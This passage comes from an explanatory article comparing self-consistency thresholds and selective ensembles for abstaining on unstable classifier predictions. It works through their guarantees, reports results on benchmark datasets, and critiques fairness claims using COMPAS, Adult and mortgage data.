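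The distance ignores the direction of each gap, so a reader needs the curves to see which group has the less stable predictions. The distance is also almost never exactly zero in a finite sample, even when the groups don't really differ. Ramdas and colleagues show that the size of these chance differences depends on the underlying distribution, which is unknown, so no single cutoff for a "significant" distance fits every dataset. A researcher can estimate the size of chance differences by shuffling people between the two groups many times and recalculating the distance after each shuffle.

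## How does a self-consistency threshold differ from a majority vote?

A majority vote returns a label however close the vote is. Cooper and colleagues instead have the developer choose a threshold κ (unrelated to Fleiss's kappa). The ensemble returns its most common label if the estimated self-consistency is at least κ, and abstains otherwise. With two labels, this amounts to requiring a supermajority, because self-consistency depends only on the winning label's vote share.

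### The threshold as a supermajority

For a large ensemble with two labels, self-consistency is (1 + m²)/2, where m is the difference between the two vote shares. Setting this equal to κ and solving for the winning share gives

required share = (1 + √(2κ − 1)) ÷ 2

At κ = 0.75, 85.4% of the models must agree. A 76–25 vote has a self-consistency of 0.624, so the ensemble would abstain. The threshold is easy to misread as requiring agreement from three quarters of the models, especially because Cooper and colleagues' term for the result in their pseudocode is "κ-majority prediction".

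| κ | Winning share needed, two labels | Votes needed out of 101, two labels | Winning share that is always enough, any number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 56 | 70.7% |
| 0.6 | 72.4% | 74 | 77.5% |
| 0.75 | 85.4% | 87 | 86.6% |
| 0.9 | 94.7% | 96 | 94.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 101 | 100% |

A developer with a two-label task therefore doesn't need to count pairs of models. Requiring a vote share of at least 85.4% would produce the same abstentions as κ = 0.75, apart from rounding in small ensembles. Self-consistency adds a way to interpret this threshold, since two models drawn at random would disagree one time in four about a person who just meets it.

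Cooper and colleagues describe simple majority voting as one instance of a self-consistency threshold. This is exact for the distribution of all possible models, where κ = 0.5 corresponds to a winning share of 50%, but only approximate for a finite ensemble, where the self-consistency estimate for a close vote falls slightly below 0.5. With 101 models, a 56–45 majority gives an estimate of 0.501 and passes the 0.5 threshold, but a 55–46 majority gives 0.499 and fails.

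A vote among B models passes a self-consistency threshold of κ = 0.5 only if the winning label leads by at least √B votes. For 101 models, √B is 10.05, so the lead must be at least 11. If all possible models were evenly divided on a case, √B would also be the standard deviation of the lead, so an ensemble of 101 would abstain about two times in three. A developer would have to lower κ to 0.495 to get an ordinary majority vote from 101 models, but Cooper and colleagues' algorithm only accepts values from 0.5 to 1.

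### When there are more than two labels

With three or more labels, the winning label's share of the votes no longer determines self-consistency. In the earlier example, one label had 55% of the votes and three had 15% each, which gave a self-consistency of 0.37. An even split between two labels gives 0.50, so the tie scores higher even though only the first case has a majority label.

A low threshold can therefore produce odd decisions. Suppose 68% of the models choose one of ten labels and the rest divide evenly among the other nine. Self-consistency is 0.47, so a large ensemble would abstain with κ = 0.5. With the same threshold, it could still return a label when the models split evenly between two labels, because self-consistency is then 0.5.

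The ranking is correct for pairs of models, since two models agree more often in the tied case. But the person concerned receives the winning label, and may want to know how likely another model is to return it. That probability is the winning label's vote share, which is 55% in the majority case and 50% in the tied case. With many labels, vote share is therefore the better guide to the models' support for the label the ensemble returns.

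At high thresholds, the choice between self-consistency and majority vote hardly matters. For a given winning share, self-consistency is highest when all the other models choose the same second label and lowest when they scatter across many. At κ = 0.75, a large ensemble always abstains if the winning share is below 85.4% and always predicts if it is above 86.6% (the square root of 0.75). The other models' votes affect the outcome only between these figures. With a winning share of 86%, self-consistency is 0.759 if the remaining models agree with one another but 0.742 if they divide evenly among nine labels. This range is about one percentage point wide at κ = 0.75, compared with more than 20 at κ = 0.5.

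### Testing which label has the majority

The selective ensembles of Black and colleagues also abstain when the vote is close, but they do so because a close vote may not show which label is most common among all possible models. Black and colleagues call that label the mode, and it is the main prediction under 0-1 loss.

The ensemble finds the two labels with the most votes and runs a two-sided binomial test on their counts. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each of these votes, would give a split at least as uneven in either direction. If the p-value is no larger than a chosen level α, usually 0.05, the ensemble returns the leading label. With ten models, a 9–1 vote has a p-value of 0.021 and passes, while an 8–2 vote has a p-value of 0.109 and fails. With five models, even a unanimous vote fails, because a fair coin gives five identical results 6.25% of the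 time.

*Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) proved that comparing only the winner with the runner-up is valid with any number of labels, provided the test is two-sided. The researcher chooses these two labels after seeing the votes, and the winner probably owes part of its lead to luck. Researchers usually correct for this kind of selection by requiring stronger evidence. Here the two-sided test is the only correction needed, because it allows for an error in either direction although the researcher only ever declares the observed winner to be ahead.

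Their example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans before the 2016 presidential caucus. Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz had 214, and eleven other options shared the rest. The test uses only the 490 votes for the top two candidates and gives a p-value of 0.006, which is strong evidence that Trump was really ahead. Yet his share was only 31%, and two respondents picked at random would have named the same candidate only about one time in five. If the respondents were models, the test would return a label, while any self-consistency threshold in the range that Cooper and colleagues allow would make them abstain.

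The test is also more likely to return a prediction in the case above with a majority label, whereas self-consistency is higher in the tied case. If 101 models cast 56 votes for one label and 15 for each of three others, the test compares 56 with 15 and returns the majority label. When the possible models are evenly split between two labels, the test abstains at least 95% of the time, no matter how many models the developer trains.

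### What the test guarantees

Black and colleagues adapted their procedure from a method for protecting image classifiers against tampering. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) added different random noise to many copies of an image, ran one network on all the copies and took a vote. They proved that the procedure has at most a probability α of returning a class other than the one the network is most likely to choose under such noise. Black and colleagues replaced the noisy copies with separately trained models and proved the equivalent result for the main prediction.

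The guarantee limits the error rate across all runs of the procedure, including those in which it abstains. Black and colleagues also state it more strongly, as a limit on errors for "any point on which it does not abstain", but their theorem does not establish this. Suppose the possible models are almost evenly split on a case, and a developer trains 20 of them. The vote will pass the test about 4% of the time, and in nearly half of those runs the ensemble will return the less common label. The overall error rate is therefore about 2%, well within the guarantee. But when the ensemble does return a label for this case, it returns the less common one almost half the time.

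Hung and Fithian's theorem limits the overall error to at most α(1 − 1/k), where k is the number of labels. This is lower than α, and for two labels at α = 0.05 it is 2.5%. They point out that a researcher can therefore raise the test's cutoff to α × k/(k − 1) and still keep the overall error at or below α. With two labels the cutoff becomes 0.10, so a unanimous vote of five models would pass. A direct calculation confirms that the error stays below 5%, because the chance that all five models choose the label favoured by a minority of possible models is less than 1 in 32, or 3.1%.

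Black and colleagues also prove that two selective ensembles with an average abstention rate of at most β give different outputs on at most 2(α + β) of cases. Each ensemble can differ from the main prediction by returning another label, with probability at most α, or by abstaining, with average probability at most β. Adding these probabilities for both ensembles gives the bound. The same reasoning shows that an ensemble's average variance, in Domingos's sense, is at most α + β.

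The limit on disagreement is too loose to be very useful in practice. At α = 0.05 it is at least 10%, even with no abstentions. On six of the seven datasets tested, the individual models already disagreed on fewer than 10% of cases. On the seventh, German Credit, 20 models abstained on 16.5% of cases, which gives a limit of 43%.

The result is much stronger if only opposite labels count as disagreement, and abstentions do not. When two ensembles return opposite labels, at least one of them differs from the main prediction, so the probability of this is at most 2α. With two labels and 20 models per ensemble, the actual probability is far smaller. If the possible models are evenly split, an ensemble returns each label about 2.1% of the time, so two independently trained ensembles return opposite labels with probability 2 × 0.021 × 0.021, or less than 1 in 1,000. The probability is even lower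 if the possible models favour one label.

### Results on seven datasets

Black and colleagues built selective ensembles of 5, 10, 15 and 20 models from those they had trained on the seven datasets described earlier. They drew 24 ensembles of each size for each tabular dataset and 10 for each image dataset. They looked for cases where any two ensembles of the same size disagreed, and compared the selective ensembles with ordinary majority votes.

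They report no disagreement between selective ensembles of any size on any dataset. The table shows how often these ensembles abstained at α = 0.05 and how often ordinary majority votes conflicted.

| Dataset | Majority vote of 20, new seeds: cases with any disagreement | Selective ensemble of 10, new seeds: abstention rate | Selective ensemble of 20, new seeds: abstention rate | Selective ensemble of 20, one example removed: abstention rate |
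|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| Adult (income) | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Seizure | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Fashion MNIST (images) | 2.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Colorectal Histology (images) | 1.0% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% |

Black and colleagues don't count it as a disagreement when one ensemble returns a label and another abstains. Their ensembles of five abstained on every case, and the reported disagreement is still zero. For a further set of results, with α = 0.01, they specify in the caption that the zero refers to disagreement "between predicted points". Cooper and colleagues likewise treat an abstention as agreeing with either label. When abstentions are counted this way, the arithmetic above already implies that conflicts should be very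 rare.

Retraining can still change whether a person receives a label. Suppose 85% of the possible models would approve a loan applicant, and an ensemble of ten predicts only if at least nine models agree. The ensemble will approve the applicant about 54% of the time. Two ensembles trained in the same way would therefore differ on whether to predict about half the time. They are very unlikely to give the applicant opposite labels, but one may approve the applicant while the other sends the case to a human reviewer. If the reviewer usually rejects such applicants, the outcome still depends on the random seeds.

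In the five tabular datasets, selective ensembles of 20 models with new seeds abstained on a share of cases within about one percentage point of the share on which ordinary majority votes conflicted. The selective ensembles seem to have abstained on most of the cases where majority votes were unstable and on few others. Majority voting alone removed much of the instability. On German Credit, the share of cases with any disagreement fell from 57% for single models to 15.5% for majority votes of 20 models.

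Abstaining also loses some correct labels. On German Credit, the majority vote of 20 models labeled 74.7% of test cases correctly, while the selective ensemble labeled 66.4% correctly, counting abstentions as errors. The ensemble abstained on 16.5% of cases, and the difference of 8.3 percentage points means the majority vote was correct on about half of them. The ensemble also abstained more often on younger applicants (20.5%) than on older ones (13.0%), though the dataset is small, so chance could explain some of the gap.

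### How many votes each rule needs

With two labels, both rules require the winning label to have a minimum number of votes. The table compares the test at α = 0.05 with a self-consistency threshold of 0.75.

| Models in the ensemble | Votes needed to pass the test (α = 0.05) | Votes needed to pass the threshold (κ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cannot pass | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 | 13 |
| 20 | 15 | 18 |
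| 101 | 61 | 87 |
| 1,000 | 532 | 854 |
| 10,000 | 5,099 | 8,536 |
| No limit | Just over 50% | 85.4% |

With ten models and two labels, the rules are identical. Applied to the same votes, κ = 0.75 would therefore have produced the ten-model abstention rates that Black and colleagues report for German Credit, Adult, Seizure and Taiwanese Credit.

For any fixed number of models, a developer can express the two-label test as a self-consistency threshold. With 101 models, α = 0.05 is equivalent to κ = 0.515. The 60–41 vote in the earlier examples has a self-consistency of 0.513, so it falls one vote short of the threshold.

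The two rules differ more as the ensemble grows. To pass the test, the winning label must lead by roughly 2√B votes among B models. This is about 20% of the votes for 101 models but only 2% for 10,000, because a small percentage lead is stronger evidence in a larger sample. To pass the self-consistency threshold κ = 0.75, the label must lead by about 71% of the votes, regardless of the number of models.

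If 55% of the possible models would approve an applicant, an ensemble of 101 models would pass the test and approve the applicant about 16% of the time, an ensemble of 1,000 about 88% of the time, and an ensemble of 10,000 almost always. With a threshold of κ = 0.75, all three ensembles would almost certainly abstain. Under the test, an ensemble abstains because there isn't enough evidence about the majority, which more models can supply, whereas under the threshold it abstains because the models disagree, and training more of them doesn't change that.

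Cohen and colleagues observed this effect of additional votes on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. At α = 0.001, their procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 votes must therefore have had a leading class that a larger sample could identify. With more votes, the abstention rate under a self-consistency threshold would instead settle at the share of images whose true self-consistency is below κ.

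### Can a reliable majority be arbitrary?

Cooper and colleagues criticize selective ensembles, arguing that a reliable majority can still be arbitrary. In their view, such ensembles only move the arbitrariness into the rule that combines the votes.

This criticism is weak for the smaller ensembles that Black and colleagues used. With ten models and two labels, their rule is as strict as κ = 0.75. With 20 models, their rule accepts a 15–5 vote, in which 39% of model pairs disagree, while κ = 0.75 requires at least 18 matching votes.

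Black and colleagues' results at a stricter level, α = 0.01, suggest how many people this affects. At that level, an ensemble of 20 needs 17 votes instead of 15. With new random seeds, the abstention rate on German Credit rises from 16.5% to 27.0%, so about 10.5% of applicants had 15 or 16 votes for the winning label. These people get a label at α = 0.05 but would not at κ = 0.75. The figures for the other two-label datasets are 1.6% for Adult, 1.3% for Taiwanese Credit and 1.0% for Seizure. All four figures slightly underestimate the difference between the rules because they leave out people with 17 votes. The criticism therefore matters for German Credit but affects few people in the three larger datasets.

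With thousands of models, the majority-vote test would accept majorities of 51%. Whether such a label is arbitrary depends on what the agency deploys. If it deploys a single model, a person whose label has 55% support could easily have received the other one, even if the majority is estimated reliably. If it deploys the whole ensemble of 10,000, retraining all of them would almost always produce the same label. The decision would then no longer depend on which models the agency happened to train, and that dependence was Black and Fredrikson's reason for calling some decisions arbitrary.

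Cooper and colleagues have a further objection that using a larger ensemble would not resolve. They interpret disagreement among the models as a sign that the learning process isn't confident enough to justify either decision. On this view, a 55% majority is weak support for refusing someone a loan, even if the bank could reproduce that majority indefinitely. No significance test can settle how much support a decision needs. The objection also assumes that agreement among retrained models is the right measure of support, which needs a separate argument because the models can all agree on a wrong label.

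The majority-vote test identifies which label most possible models would choose, while the self-consistency threshold is based on how likely another model would be to decide differently. An agency needs the test if it wants repeated runs of its ensemble to give the same answer, and the threshold if it wants to act only when its models largely agree.

Only the test, however, comes with a guarantee. Cooper and colleagues compare an estimate of self-consistency with κ, but do not limit how often the estimate passes when the true value is below κ. Suppose 80% of the possible models favour one label, so the true self-consistency is 0.68. An ensemble of ten still reaches the nine votes needed for κ = 0.75 about 38% of the time, and an ensemble of 101 reaches the required 87 votes about 7% of the time.

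A developer can also get a guarantee for the threshold by using the lower confidence bound that Cohen and colleagues calculate when they need to know how large the leading class's share is, not just which class leads. The true share will exceed this bound with a chosen probability, such as 95%. With two labels, an ensemble could return its winning label only if the bound is at least 85.4%. For 101 models this would take 93 votes, compared with 87 for Cooper and colleagues' rule and 61 for the test.

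## What happens when a classifier abstains on predictions with low self-consistency?

Cooper and colleagues built the threshold κ into a procedure, Algorithm 1, and tested it on nine prediction tasks. The inputs are the training data, a training procedure, the number of models B, the threshold κ and the case to predict. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Start an empty list of predictions.
2. Draw a bootstrap replicate of the training data.
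3. Train a model on the replicate.
4. Add the model's label for the case to the list.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list holds B labels.
6. Calculate the self-consistency of the labels.
7. If it is at least κ, return the most common label. Otherwise, abstain.

The first five steps are ordinary bagging, and only the last two differ from a majority vote. As written, the procedure trains B new models for every case, but a developer would train them once and reuse them. Running it on a whole test set splits the cases into a prediction set, which gets labels, and an abstention set, which doesn't.

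### Simple and super ensembling

The model in step 3 can be a single model of a standard type, such as a decision tree (simple ensembling), or a bagged ensemble (super ensembling). To form each bagged ensemble, the procedure draws further replicates from the replicate in step 2, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote with no option to abstain. It then applies the threshold to the votes of B such ensembles. For COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues used 101 ensembles of 51 models each, or 5,151 models for each train/test split.

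Super ensembling abstains less because the first round of voting hides much of the disagreement. For example, 70% of the possible models would label the earlier applicant "will default". With a threshold of κ = 0.75, a simple ensemble would almost certainly abstain. If the 51 models in a bagged ensemble were independent, their majority would be "will default" about 99.9% of the time. Nearly all 101 ensembles would then agree, and the super ensemble would return that label.

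Under the same assumption, a super ensemble would typically return a label once about 57% of individual models favoured it, whereas simple ensembling requires about 85%. The true threshold for super ensembling is somewhat higher than 57%, because the models within each bagged ensemble share a replicate and tend to make the same mistakes.

Cooper and colleagues criticize selective ensembles for accepting slim majorities, but super ensembling also accepts some, because it tests whether a repeated vote would give the same result, not how large the majority was. It suits a developer who wants labels that stay the same after retraining. Simple ensembling is better for a developer who regards disagreement among individual models as a reason not to decide.

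Super ensembling can also err more often than simple ensembling on the cases it labels, because it keeps many of the difficult cases that simple ensembling rejects. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a repeatable majority on such a case may be wrong. They also tried averaging the models' scores instead of counting votes, and saw no major differences.

### Why abstaining cannot lower self-consistency

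Cooper and colleagues prove that allowing a procedure to abstain never makes it less self-consistent. They count an abstention as agreeing with both labels because, they argue, its purpose is to avoid inconsistent predictions. The result follows directly from this choice, since replacing a label with an abstention can remove a disagreement but never create one.

Suppose a developer runs Algorithm 1 ten times on new replicates. For one applicant, four runs return "will default", one returns "will repay" and five abstain. Only four of the 45 pairs of runs contain opposite labels, so self-consistency is 41/45, or 0.91. If an abstention counted as a third outcome, 29 pairs would disagree and self-consistency would be 16/45, or 0.36.

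Under the first rule, a procedure that abstained on everyone would have a perfect self-consistency of 1. Cooper and colleagues used another round of bootstrapping to measure the self-consistency of Algorithm 1, and they report that nearly all cases scored 1. Their counting rule makes such a result much easier to get, though the rule is reasonable for someone worried only about contradictory labels.

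### Results on nine tasks

The nine tasks are COMPAS, the Old Adult income data, South German Credit, Taiwan Credit, three tasks from newer Californian census data, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas in 2017. The mortgage data come from records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Cooper and colleagues cleaned these records and released them with software for using them. The datasets range from 690 records (South German Credit) to 576,978 (Texas mortgages).

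For every task, they set κ = 0.75, trained 101 replicates, and reserved 20% to 30% of the data for testing. They repeated this on ten random train/test splits, or five for the mortgage data and the newer census data. They ran logistic regression, decision trees and random forests on all nine tasks, and neural networks and support vector machines on some. As a baseline, they averaged the results of the individual models.

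The table gives their results for random forests on six of the tasks. Each cell shows the value for the first group named in its row, then the value for the second. The error rates for the two ensembles cover only the cases where they made a prediction.

| Task and groups | Abstention, simple | Abstention, super | Error, single models | Error, simple | Error, super |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (non-white / white) | 53.9% / 53.6% | 10.6% / 10.8% | 36.9% / 35.9% | 23.3% / 23.9% | 32.3% / 30.2% |
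| Old Adult (women / men) | 11.2% / 28.4% | 2.0% / 5.4% | 9.0% / 21.2% | 4.2% / 10.7% | 6.6% / 17.3% |
| Taiwan Credit (women / men) | 24.0% / 28.1% | 3.9% / 4.7% | 20.5% / 23.3% | 12.0% / 13.9% | 15.8% / 18.3% |
| Public health insurance, California (non-white / white) | 50.0% / 46.4% | 13.8% / 12.6% | 34.0% / 31.3% | 21.4% / 18.5% | 27.9% / 25.3% |
| New York mortgages (Hispanic / non-Hispanic) | 33.9% / 30.3% | 9.5% / 8.1% | 19.1% / 18.0% | 5.8% / 6.3% | 13.7% / 12.7% |
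| Texas mortgages (Hispanic / non-Hispanic) | 31.9% / 25.7% | 13.2% / 10.7% | 17.3% / 14.0% | 5.3% / 4.1% | 10.5% / 8.3% |

On COMPAS, about half the cases had self-consistency below 0.7, so simple ensembling left more than half of the defendants without a prediction. Super ensembling reduced that to about 11%, but lost most of the accuracy gain.

The type of model matters as much as the dataset. Logistic regression is far more stable than random forests, and a simple ensemble of logistic regressions abstained on about 1% of cases in the Californian income task and 2% in the New York mortgage data. Error barely changed on these two tasks because there were few unstable cases to remove. Even on COMPAS, logistic regression abstained on about 23% of cases, compared with 54% for random forests. Cooper and colleagues report that accuracy on the COMPAS training data was in the mid-90s (percent)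 for random forests and the low 70s for logistic regression. The forests had fitted the records in each replicate much more closely, which helps explain why their predictions changed so often.

A single logistic regression model labels every COMPAS case and gets about 33% of them wrong. The super ensemble of random forests requires thousands of training runs and gets 30% to 32% wrong among the cases where it doesn't abstain. Some of the instability that the ensembles removed therefore came from choosing an unstable type of model.

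### How inaccurate are the rejected predictions?

On Old Adult with random forests, single models erred on 17% of all cases. The error rate was 8% on the cases where the simple ensemble made a prediction, 14% on those where the super ensemble did, and close to 40% on the cases that the simple ensemble rejected.

Cooper and colleagues had expected the abstention set to have more errors. The errors in the abstention and prediction sets must add up to the errors in the whole test set, so if bias and noise are spread evenly between them, the set with higher variance must have the higher error rate. But bias may not be spread evenly, because models may agree on a wrong label.

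With two labels, however, disagreement between the models guarantees part of the high error on unstable cases. If the models split evenly, half of them are wrong whichever label is correct. If a case falls below κ = 0.75, at least 15 of the 101 models predict each label, so at least 15 must be wrong.

An error rate of 40% also means that single models were right on 60% of the rejected cases, so whether abstaining helps overall depends on who decides those cases instead. The group figures imply that simple ensembling rejected about 23% of the Old Adult cases and super ensembling about 4%. Assuming human reviewers had the same error rate on both sets, simple ensembling would give fewer errors overall than super ensembling only if that rate were below about 38%. If the reviewers did no better than the single models did on the rejected cases, super ensembling would be at least as accurate overall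 and would leave them far fewer cases to review.

### Are the benchmarks close to fair?

Cooper and colleagues draw from these experiments the much broader conclusion that most fair classification benchmarks are "close-to-fair" once researchers account for arbitrariness, even before they apply any fairness-improving method. If they are right, many published methods have been correcting disparities that came largely from studying too few models.

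The usual fairness tests compare error rates between groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without an outcome whom the model predicts will have it. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. For single logistic regression models on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report average gaps between white and non-white defendants of only 2.1 percentage points in false positives and 2.4 in false negatives. These averages include every test case, so the small gaps do not depend on abstention.

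But the false positive and false negative rates in their tables don't match their definitions. The two add up to the total error rate, apart from rounding, so both must be shares of the whole group. Dividing false negatives by everyone in a group makes the rate look low when few people in that group have the outcome.

The standard rates can be calculated from the tables. The share of a group that reoffended equals the share predicted to reoffend, minus the false positives, plus the false negatives. For non-white defendants, that is 45.3% − 14.7% + 18.3%, or 48.9%. The models missed 18.3 ÷ 48.9, or 37%, of the non-white defendants who reoffended. The same calculation gives 53% for white defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the models wrongly flagged 29% of non-white defendants and 21% of white defendants. Few researchers would call these gaps, about 16 and 8 points, close to fair.

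The next table shows this calculation for false negatives from random forests. A false negative is a missed high earner in Old Adult, an approved mortgage application that the model would have denied, or a missed reoffender in COMPAS.

| Task and groups | False negatives as a share of | Single models | Simple | Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult (women / men) | the whole group | 5.3% / 11.6% | 3.5% / 7.6% | 4.9% / 10.7% |
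| Old Adult (women / men) | high earners | 46% / 37% | 46% / 29% | 45% / 35% |
| New York mortgages (Hispanic / non-Hispanic) | the whole group | 9.0% / 8.6% | 3.3% / 2.2% | 8.0% / 5.8% |
| New York mortgages (Hispanic / non-Hispanic) | approved applications | 13% / 11% | 4% / 2% | 11% / 7% |
| COMPAS (non-white / white) | the whole group | 19.0% / 19.9% | 13.4% / 17.1% | 16.9% / 19.3% |
| COMPAS (non-white / white) | reoffenders | 39% / 51% | 27% / 54% | 34% / 51% |

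Cooper and colleagues conclude that simple ensembling made predictions on Old Adult fairer, because the gap in the reported rates fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points. The standard rates support the opposite conclusion. The classifier was already more likely to miss a high income for women than for men, and that gap widened from about 10 points to 17. On COMPAS, the corresponding gap rose from about 12 points to 27.

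In the New York mortgage data, both groups' reported rates fell, but the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 1.1 with simple ensembling and 2.2 with super ensembling. Cooper and colleagues' main text gives baseline rates of 10.1% and 9.4%, but in their full results those are the false positive figures. With the standard rates, the gap hardly changes under simple ensembling and roughly doubles under super ensembling. Cooper and colleagues accept that both groups can gain accuracy while a relative measure of fairness gets worse. They add that the baseline averages many models, so a developer may not find a single model with such a small gap, whereas an ensemble produces its gap reliably.

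### What abstention removes from the comparison

The prediction set is also a different population from the full test set. On South German Credit, simple ensembles of decision trees abstained on 65% of both men and women, leaving a few dozen people in each test set. They predicted good credit for 99.6% of the remaining women and 97.7% of the remaining men. The error rates were 9.8% for women and 9.5% for men, close to the roughly 10% that each group would have had if everyone left had been predicted to have good credit. Very few applicants remained on whom the ensembles could have treated men and women differently.

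On COMPAS, the prediction set looks less equal than the full test set by another measure, the gap between the shares of non-white and white defendants predicted to reoffend. The gap was 13 points for single random forests on the full test set (48.0% versus 35.0%) and 24.3 points for the simple ensemble on the cases it kept.

Cooper and colleagues name two exceptions to near-parity, Old Adult and the Californian employment task, both in comparisons of men and women. After simple ensembling of random forests on Old Adult, the error rate was 10.7% for men and 4.2% for women. On the employment task, it fell from 24.0% to 17.5% for women and from 19.2% to 12.1% for men, so the gap widened slightly. Decision trees abstained on almost identical shares of women and men on this task, which suggests that unequal stability didn't cause the gap. Texas mortgages also exceed the three-point gap that the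 paper uses to identify exceptions. With simple ensembles of logistic regression, the error rate was 17.1% for Hispanic applicants and 13.8% for others.

### What survives of the fairness finding

The experiments much more strongly support the narrower claim that a fairness result from one model or a handful is unreliable. Cooper and colleagues trained 100,100 logistic regression models on COMPAS, with 1,001 replicates for each of 100 train/test splits. The gaps between groups varied widely and ran in both directions, though false positives were more often higher for non-white defendants. Among 1,010 random forests, one wrongly flagged 20.1% of all non-white defendants and 10.1% of all white defendants, while another wrongly flagged 17.4% and 21.2%, respectively. A researcher who trained only one of these models could have reported a serious disparity against either group.

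Training data explain only part of that spread. The three forests with the largest false positive gaps against non-white defendants all came from the same train/test split, so the particular people in that test set probably contributed too. Training more models on one split would not reveal this, so researchers need to vary the test set as well.

*Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) supports the concern about reliability. It cites a study which found that group fairness measures varied substantially between training runs. Zhang and Chu's own experiments kept the trained model, records and decision threshold fixed, and changed how computers carried out the calculations. One reduced-precision version of a language model passed a fairness audit that the full-precision version had failed. Ordinary changes in arithmetic rarely altered a verdict, and whenever a verdict did change,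 the pass mark was within the margin of sampling error.

Some evidence suggests that removing variance does not generally make a classifier fairer. *On Fairness and Stability* (2023), which appeared at about the same time as Cooper and colleagues' work, reports that variance can offset other sources of unfairness. On COMPAS, making XGBoost (a method that builds decision trees in sequence) more stable overall and across groups led to unfairness. The standard false negative rates above are consistent with this for random forests. Cooper and colleagues correctly respond that the other study covers fewer tasks and does not examine arbitrariness or abstention, but these limitations do not explain the COMPAS result.

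Cooper and colleagues object to common ways of measuring unfairness, which they think can give false conclusions and hide arbitrary decisions. They say they are not denying that unfair models exist. Their objection stands, but their tables do not establish that most of the benchmarks are close to fair by the standard definitions.

### Who goes without a prediction?

A classifier can abstain more often for one group than for another. With random forests on Old Adult, simple ensembling abstained on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Super ensembling reduced these rates to 5.4% and 2.0%, which Cooper and colleagues describe as more equal. The gap shrank from 17.2 points to 3.4, but men were still more than two and a half times as likely as women to get no prediction.

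Cooper and colleagues point out that such large differences were rare in the other tasks. On COMPAS, the random forests' abstention rates for white and non-white defendants differed by less than one point. The gaps in the mortgage data were moderate. In New York, simple ensembles of random forests abstained on 35.6% of non-white applicants and 29.3% of white ones, and in Texas, decision trees abstained on 40.3% of Hispanic applicants and 33.0% of others.

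Cooper and colleagues argue that it is better to abstain unevenly across groups than to give one group more inaccurate and arbitrary predictions. This is persuasive if the process that decides the abstained cases is competent and prompt. If it is slow, or if the reviewers are prejudiced, the group with more abstentions is harmed more. Their experiments did not include a reviewer, so the results cannot show which would happen.

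*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining when a classifier's confidence is low can widen differences in accuracy between groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining may even lower accuracy for the groups that already have the worst predictions, because uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little data. With the random forests in the first table, however, error fell for both groups in every task. On Old Adult, men's error rate still stayed roughly two and a half times that of women.

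*Unequal Uncertainty* models a process in which a human decision-maker must decide without seeing a prediction when the system abstains. Groups with higher abstention rates therefore depend more on unaided human judgment.

A developer can instead make group fairness part of the rule for abstaining. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) designed an algorithm that adjusts an existing classifier's scores to meet limits on both abstention and group disparities. The adjustment needs only unlabeled cases, and with enough of them it can meet those limits however accurate the original classifier is. In their experiments, moderate abstention rates allowed the classifier to satisfy the fairness limits without the usual loss of accuracy. But the method uses only one classifier's scores, so a developer who also wants predictions that stay the same when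 the model is retrained would still need to compare several models.

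## How should the threshold and the number of models be chosen?

Cooper and colleagues used κ = 0.75 only as an illustration and say that the right value depends on the task. The definition of self-consistency doesn't favour any particular value, so a developer has to decide how much instability, human review or error is acceptable and work out κ from that.

### Setting κ

One way to choose the threshold κ is to limit the chance that retraining changes a person's label. If the agency deploys a single model, this chance is 1 − SC, so keeping it to 5% requires κ = 0.95. With two labels, about 97.4% of the models must then agree. If the agency instead returns the ensemble's winning label, it may want at most a 5% chance that one further model would contradict that label. In that case 95% of the models must agree, which corresponds to κ = 0.905. At κ = 0.75, the first chance can be as high as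 25% and the second as high as 14.6%.

The developer can also choose κ based on how many cases reviewers can handle. If they can take 10% of cases, the developer calculates self-consistency for a recent sample and sets κ so that 10% of the sample falls below it. This doesn't require true labels, but a threshold that rejects only 10% may not exist. With random forests on COMPAS, nearly a quarter of cases were close to an even split, so a threshold even slightly above 0.5 would reject far more than 10%. The developer would then need a more stable type of model, or super ensembling.

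A third approach weighs missed errors against unnecessary reviews. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) distinguishes "audit cost", which arises when a system sends a correct prediction to a reviewer, from "audit risk", which arises when it lets a wrong one through. Raising κ increases audit cost and reduces audit risk.

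The following example uses invented numbers. A wrong decision costs $1,000 and a review costs $100. The developer has 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and groups them by self-consistency. The last two columns include the cost of the reviewers' mistakes.

| Self-consistency | Cases | Wrong labels | Cost of using the labels | Cost of review if reviewers err 20% of the time | Cost of review if reviewers err 2% of the time |
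|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 100 | 40 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 100 | 25 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 |
| 0.75 to 0.9 | 200 | 28 | $28,000 | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| 0.9 and above | 600 | 30 | $30,000 | $180,000 | $72,000 |

κ should be 0.6 with the less accurate reviewers, because review is then worthwhile only for the least stable group, and 0.9 with the more accurate ones. The models are the same in both cases, and 0.75 is not the best choice in either.

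Banerjee and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, which makes review look as attractive as possible. A developer should measure reviewers' accuracy on the unstable cases, since these may be hard for people too. The calculation also treats low self-consistency only as a sign that the prediction may be wrong. An agency that objects to arbitrary decisions even when they are correct would have to add a penalty for arbitrariness and choose its size itself, because it can't be estimated from data.

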